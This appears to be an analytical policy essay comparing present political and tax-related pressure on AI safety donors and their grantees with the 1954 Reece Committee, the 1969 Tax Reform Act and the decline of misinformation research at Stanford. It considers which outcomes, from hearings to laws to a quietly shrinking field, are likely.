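AI regulation has support in both parties. According to The Stanford Review, the Hugging Face break-in became public on 21 July 2026. Two days later, the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. The Review points out that both men have taken donations from Anthropic. Tegmark appeared with Sanders and on Steve Bannon's podcast on the same day. Forlini reported that some people fear the attacks on effective altruism will destroy this common ground.

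But these politicians might not protect Moskovitz and Tuna. Republican Senator Josh Hawley wants strict rules for AI companies, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After Avoiding New Taxes, Here's How Philanthropy Can Prepare* (2025) names him among those who object to the perceived partisanship of large foundations. He could vote for an AI safety law and also for a tax on the donors who campaigned for it. Criticism from the left could have a similar effect. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* calls the philosophy "extremely useful to the ultrarich seeking to amass power", a criticism closer to Wright Patman's populism than to Reece's hunt for socialists.

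#### What the law protects now

The courts gave Reece's targets little help. The Supreme Court did not rule until 1957, in *Watkins v. United States*, that Congress has no power to expose people merely for the sake of exposure. A year later, in *NAACP v. Alabama*, it stopped Alabama from demanding the NAACP's membership list.

Section 7217 of the tax code, which bans political requests for audits, also carries penalties. IRS employees must report such a request, and a willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The law protects a donor only if an employee is willing to report a superior.

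The legal form of a donor's organisation also matters. Capital Research Center pointed out that donors who give through a limited liability company have accepted no tax exemption, so Congress has less of a claim on them. Coefficient Giving is such a company, but much of the money it directs comes from the tax-exempt Good Ventures Foundation.

### The fellows and the Kennedy grants

The closest parallel to the Horizon fellowships comes from 1969. The Ford Foundation had given a little over $130,000 to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy. The average was about $16,000 each, or roughly $135,000 in 2023 prices, somewhat more than the $105,000 a year that most Horizon fellows received. In both cases a large donor paid the living costs of people who had worked in politics or were about to, and the sums were tiny compared with the donor's wealth.

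Kennedy was dead when his aides received their grants, so Ford could not have bought his vote. Critics could only say that it had rewarded his staff or was supporting them until their next campaign. Horizon's fellows had a much greater opportunity for influence because they worked in congressional offices while senators were drafting AI bills. Ford's grants looked more partisan because all eight recipients had worked for the same Democrat, while Horizon had placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats by November 2025.

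Congress responded in 1969 by making foundations get advance IRS approval of their procedures for such grants. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation* ranks this rule among the Act's most far-reaching reforms. The rule would do little about Horizon, however, because it covers a foundation's own grants to individuals, and Open Philanthropy gave its money to a separate non-profit that chose the fellows. An updated rule could make intermediaries disclose their selection criteria as well as their donors.

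### Three differences

Ford and Rockefeller paid for work in many fields, so an attack on their social science did not affect most of their grantees. AI safety gets about half its philanthropic money from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and a successful attack on them would hurt nearly every part of the field at once. They can point to their spending on malaria, much as Dean Rusk pointed to Rockefeller's work on yellow fever, but that spending would not replace lost funding for AI safety. Concentration also gives today's critics a better case than Dodd had. He had to infer a common purpose from cooperation among dozens of organisations, while they can read one funder's list of grants.

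The donors' Anthropic shares also help the critics, because some of Good Ventures' grantees work on rules that Anthropic would have to follow. The Ford Foundation held about 90 per cent of the Ford Motor Company's stock in the 1950s, but the grants that upset Reece went to social scientists rather than to people inspecting cars. Existing law does little about such potential conflicts of interest. The 1969 limits on shareholdings were meant to stop foundations from controlling businesses, and Good Ventures owns at most about 0.8 per cent of Anthropic.

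Congress dealt with Patman's list of practices without judging anyone's ideas, and it could require disclosure of such holdings in the same way. It is wrong to call every question about the donors McCarthyism, because asking what shares a foundation owns is quite different from asking what its grantees believe.

The attackers have also changed. Robert Hutchins accused Reece of acting from political ambition and old grudges, but nobody seems to have accused him of having a financial stake in silencing the foundations. Leading the Future, a super PAC, backs Leamer's group. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Brockman's contribution alone is more than 200 times Reece's $115,000 budget, and still well over ten times after adjusting for inflation.

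If the critics' reasoning about Moskovitz is sound, readers should discount what these people say too. But money also keeps a campaign going, and Reece often lacked it. The two camps also partly overlap. The New Republic notes that Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel have both funded parts of the effective altruism movement.

Officials can also act without waiting for a committee. In a letter of 2 September 2026 (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), senators asked about a *New York Post* report that the Treasury was preparing a "blueprint" for taking away the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Administration officials reportedly wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. The letter names no AI safety donor. If the report is accurate, though, the administration was considering imposing on other donors a penalty that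 Reece could only recommend.

### Why 1954 and 1969 ended differently

In 1954, Reece accused foundations of un-American ideas and of working as a network, but no law followed. Congress legislated in 1969, after those charges had faded. By then it had Patman's evidence, a Treasury study, a scandal over political grants, and a tax bill already in progress at a time when the government was short of money. Two cases are too few to establish which of these mattered most. But the charges of disloyalty and conspiracy, which make the present look most like 1954, are poor predictors of legislation.

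#### Hearings without a law

A committee like Reece's would investigate beliefs. It would subpoena grantees' essays and internal discussions more than their financial records, call mostly critics as witnesses, and draft no legislation. Its chairman would announce his conclusions before the documents arrived.

House Republicans have been eager to investigate non-profits. In early 2026, Jason Smith and the other 25 Republicans on the Ways and Means Committee urged the Treasury to crack down on groups that promote what they called "anti-American and/or pro-terrorist ideals", according to Fox News' *Tax committee Republicans press for Treasury crackdown on nonprofits*. The committee had referred 11 organisations for possible loss of their tax exemptions over allegations involving antisemitism, crime, terrorism and foreign influence. The organisations denied wrongdoing.

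Smith later said of the groups opposing data centres, "This is not an organic grassroots movement", as RedState reported. Sacks had said almost the same about distrust of AI. Smith could easily move from one target to the other, but he will run out of time if Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

#### A law after documented abuses

The warning signs that a law was coming would be less dramatic. The Treasury or a congressional research office might start a general study of foundations. A committee might send the same financial questions to conservative and liberal donors, or members of both parties might sponsor a bill that names practices but no organisations.

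One of these signs has already appeared in a weak form. At a Ways and Means hearing in February 2026, witnesses called by both parties agreed that charities' annual tax form should identify foreign donations, according to Jewish Insider's *Foreign funding of U.S. nonprofits takes center stage at House hearing* (2026). Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said he would "love to be participating" in that reform, but he and other Democrats also wanted to act against undisclosed money in elections. Such a law would make gifts from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, more visible, but it would probably not affect gifts from Moskovitz.

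Disclosure laws that look harmless can later supply the evidence for stricter rules. Congress limited charities' lobbying in 1934 and made foundations file annual financial reports from 1943. Patman built his case from such filings. A requirement now to list foreign donors or individual shareholdings might have the same effect in the 2030s.

Foundation leaders helped Congress make its case against foundations. In 1968 Alan Pifer of the Carnegie Corporation wrote that no institution had greater freedom than a foundation, since it was subject to neither the market nor elections. Wormser had made the same observation in 1958 as an accusation, but Pifer thought this freedom gave foundations a duty to press for social reform.

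People disagree about how much the 1969 law frightened foundations. The historian Stanley Katz wrote that it made the major ones "ostentatiously careful" about political controversy. Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969* (2018) calls this the consensus but argues that the record is more complicated. According to Capital Research Center, an official history that the Rockefeller Foundation released in 2013 credits the law with helping to restore Congress's confidence in private foundations. The foundation had an interest in presenting it that way. Still, the legal framework has hardly changed since 1969, and foundations have defeated most attempts to alter it, including the higher tax that the House passed in 2025. A law with clear rules might harm AI safety donors less in the long run than years of investigation without one.

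#### A field that shrinks without a law

American research on online misinformation has lost staff and funding since 2023, although Congress did not ban it. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms, opened in 2019 under Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. During the 2020 election it worked with the University of Washington and other partners to track false claims about voting, and the group reported some posts to the platforms. Republicans later called this censorship on the government's behalf. In 2023 a House committee under Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, subpoenaed Stanford's records, and private plaintiffs sued the researchers.

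Stamos stepped down that November. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down, that it had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and that legal costs had reached millions of dollars. Stanford denied giving in to outside pressure. It said that work on child safety would continue and that the observatory's founding grants were about to run out. Later that month the Supreme Court dismissed a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation.

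As with Kinsey in 1954, the political attack was one of several causes. The founding grants would have expired anyway. But any donor thinking of replacing them could see that subpoenas and lawsuits might follow, and the Supreme Court's decision came too late to help.

AI safety should be more resilient than misinformation research. Many of its organisations are independent charities, so they do not depend on a university that has other reasons to avoid angering Congress. They also rely much less on federal grants. The observatory had angered people who believed it had suppressed their speech, and AI safety has not angered a comparable group. Its main donor can also afford lawyers. If 20 grantees each ran up $1 million in legal bills, the total would be 2 per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to direct to AI work in 2026.

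Misinformation research and AI safety both depend on companies for access. Misinformation researchers lost much of their data when X ended free access in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024. METR and other evaluators need AI companies to let them examine unreleased models, and a company under political pressure could quietly stop doing so.

Most signs of this outcome would come from the groups themselves. Legal fees would take up a growing share of their budgets, universities would let contracts lapse, and sponsors of donor-advised funds would start refusing payments. Researchers might drop politically awkward subjects without announcing it. None of this was visible by December 2026, when grants were still growing, but such signs may take time to appear. More than a year passed between the subpoena to Stanford and Platformer's report.

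The earliest sign of political pressure may be a change in what the donors fund. Good Ventures stopped funding several areas in 2024 without being subpoenaed, and its grantees had to look for other funders. If Coefficient Giving began to favour technical research over policy work, or stopped paying for fellowships in Congress, hundreds of people would be affected before any committee held a hearing.
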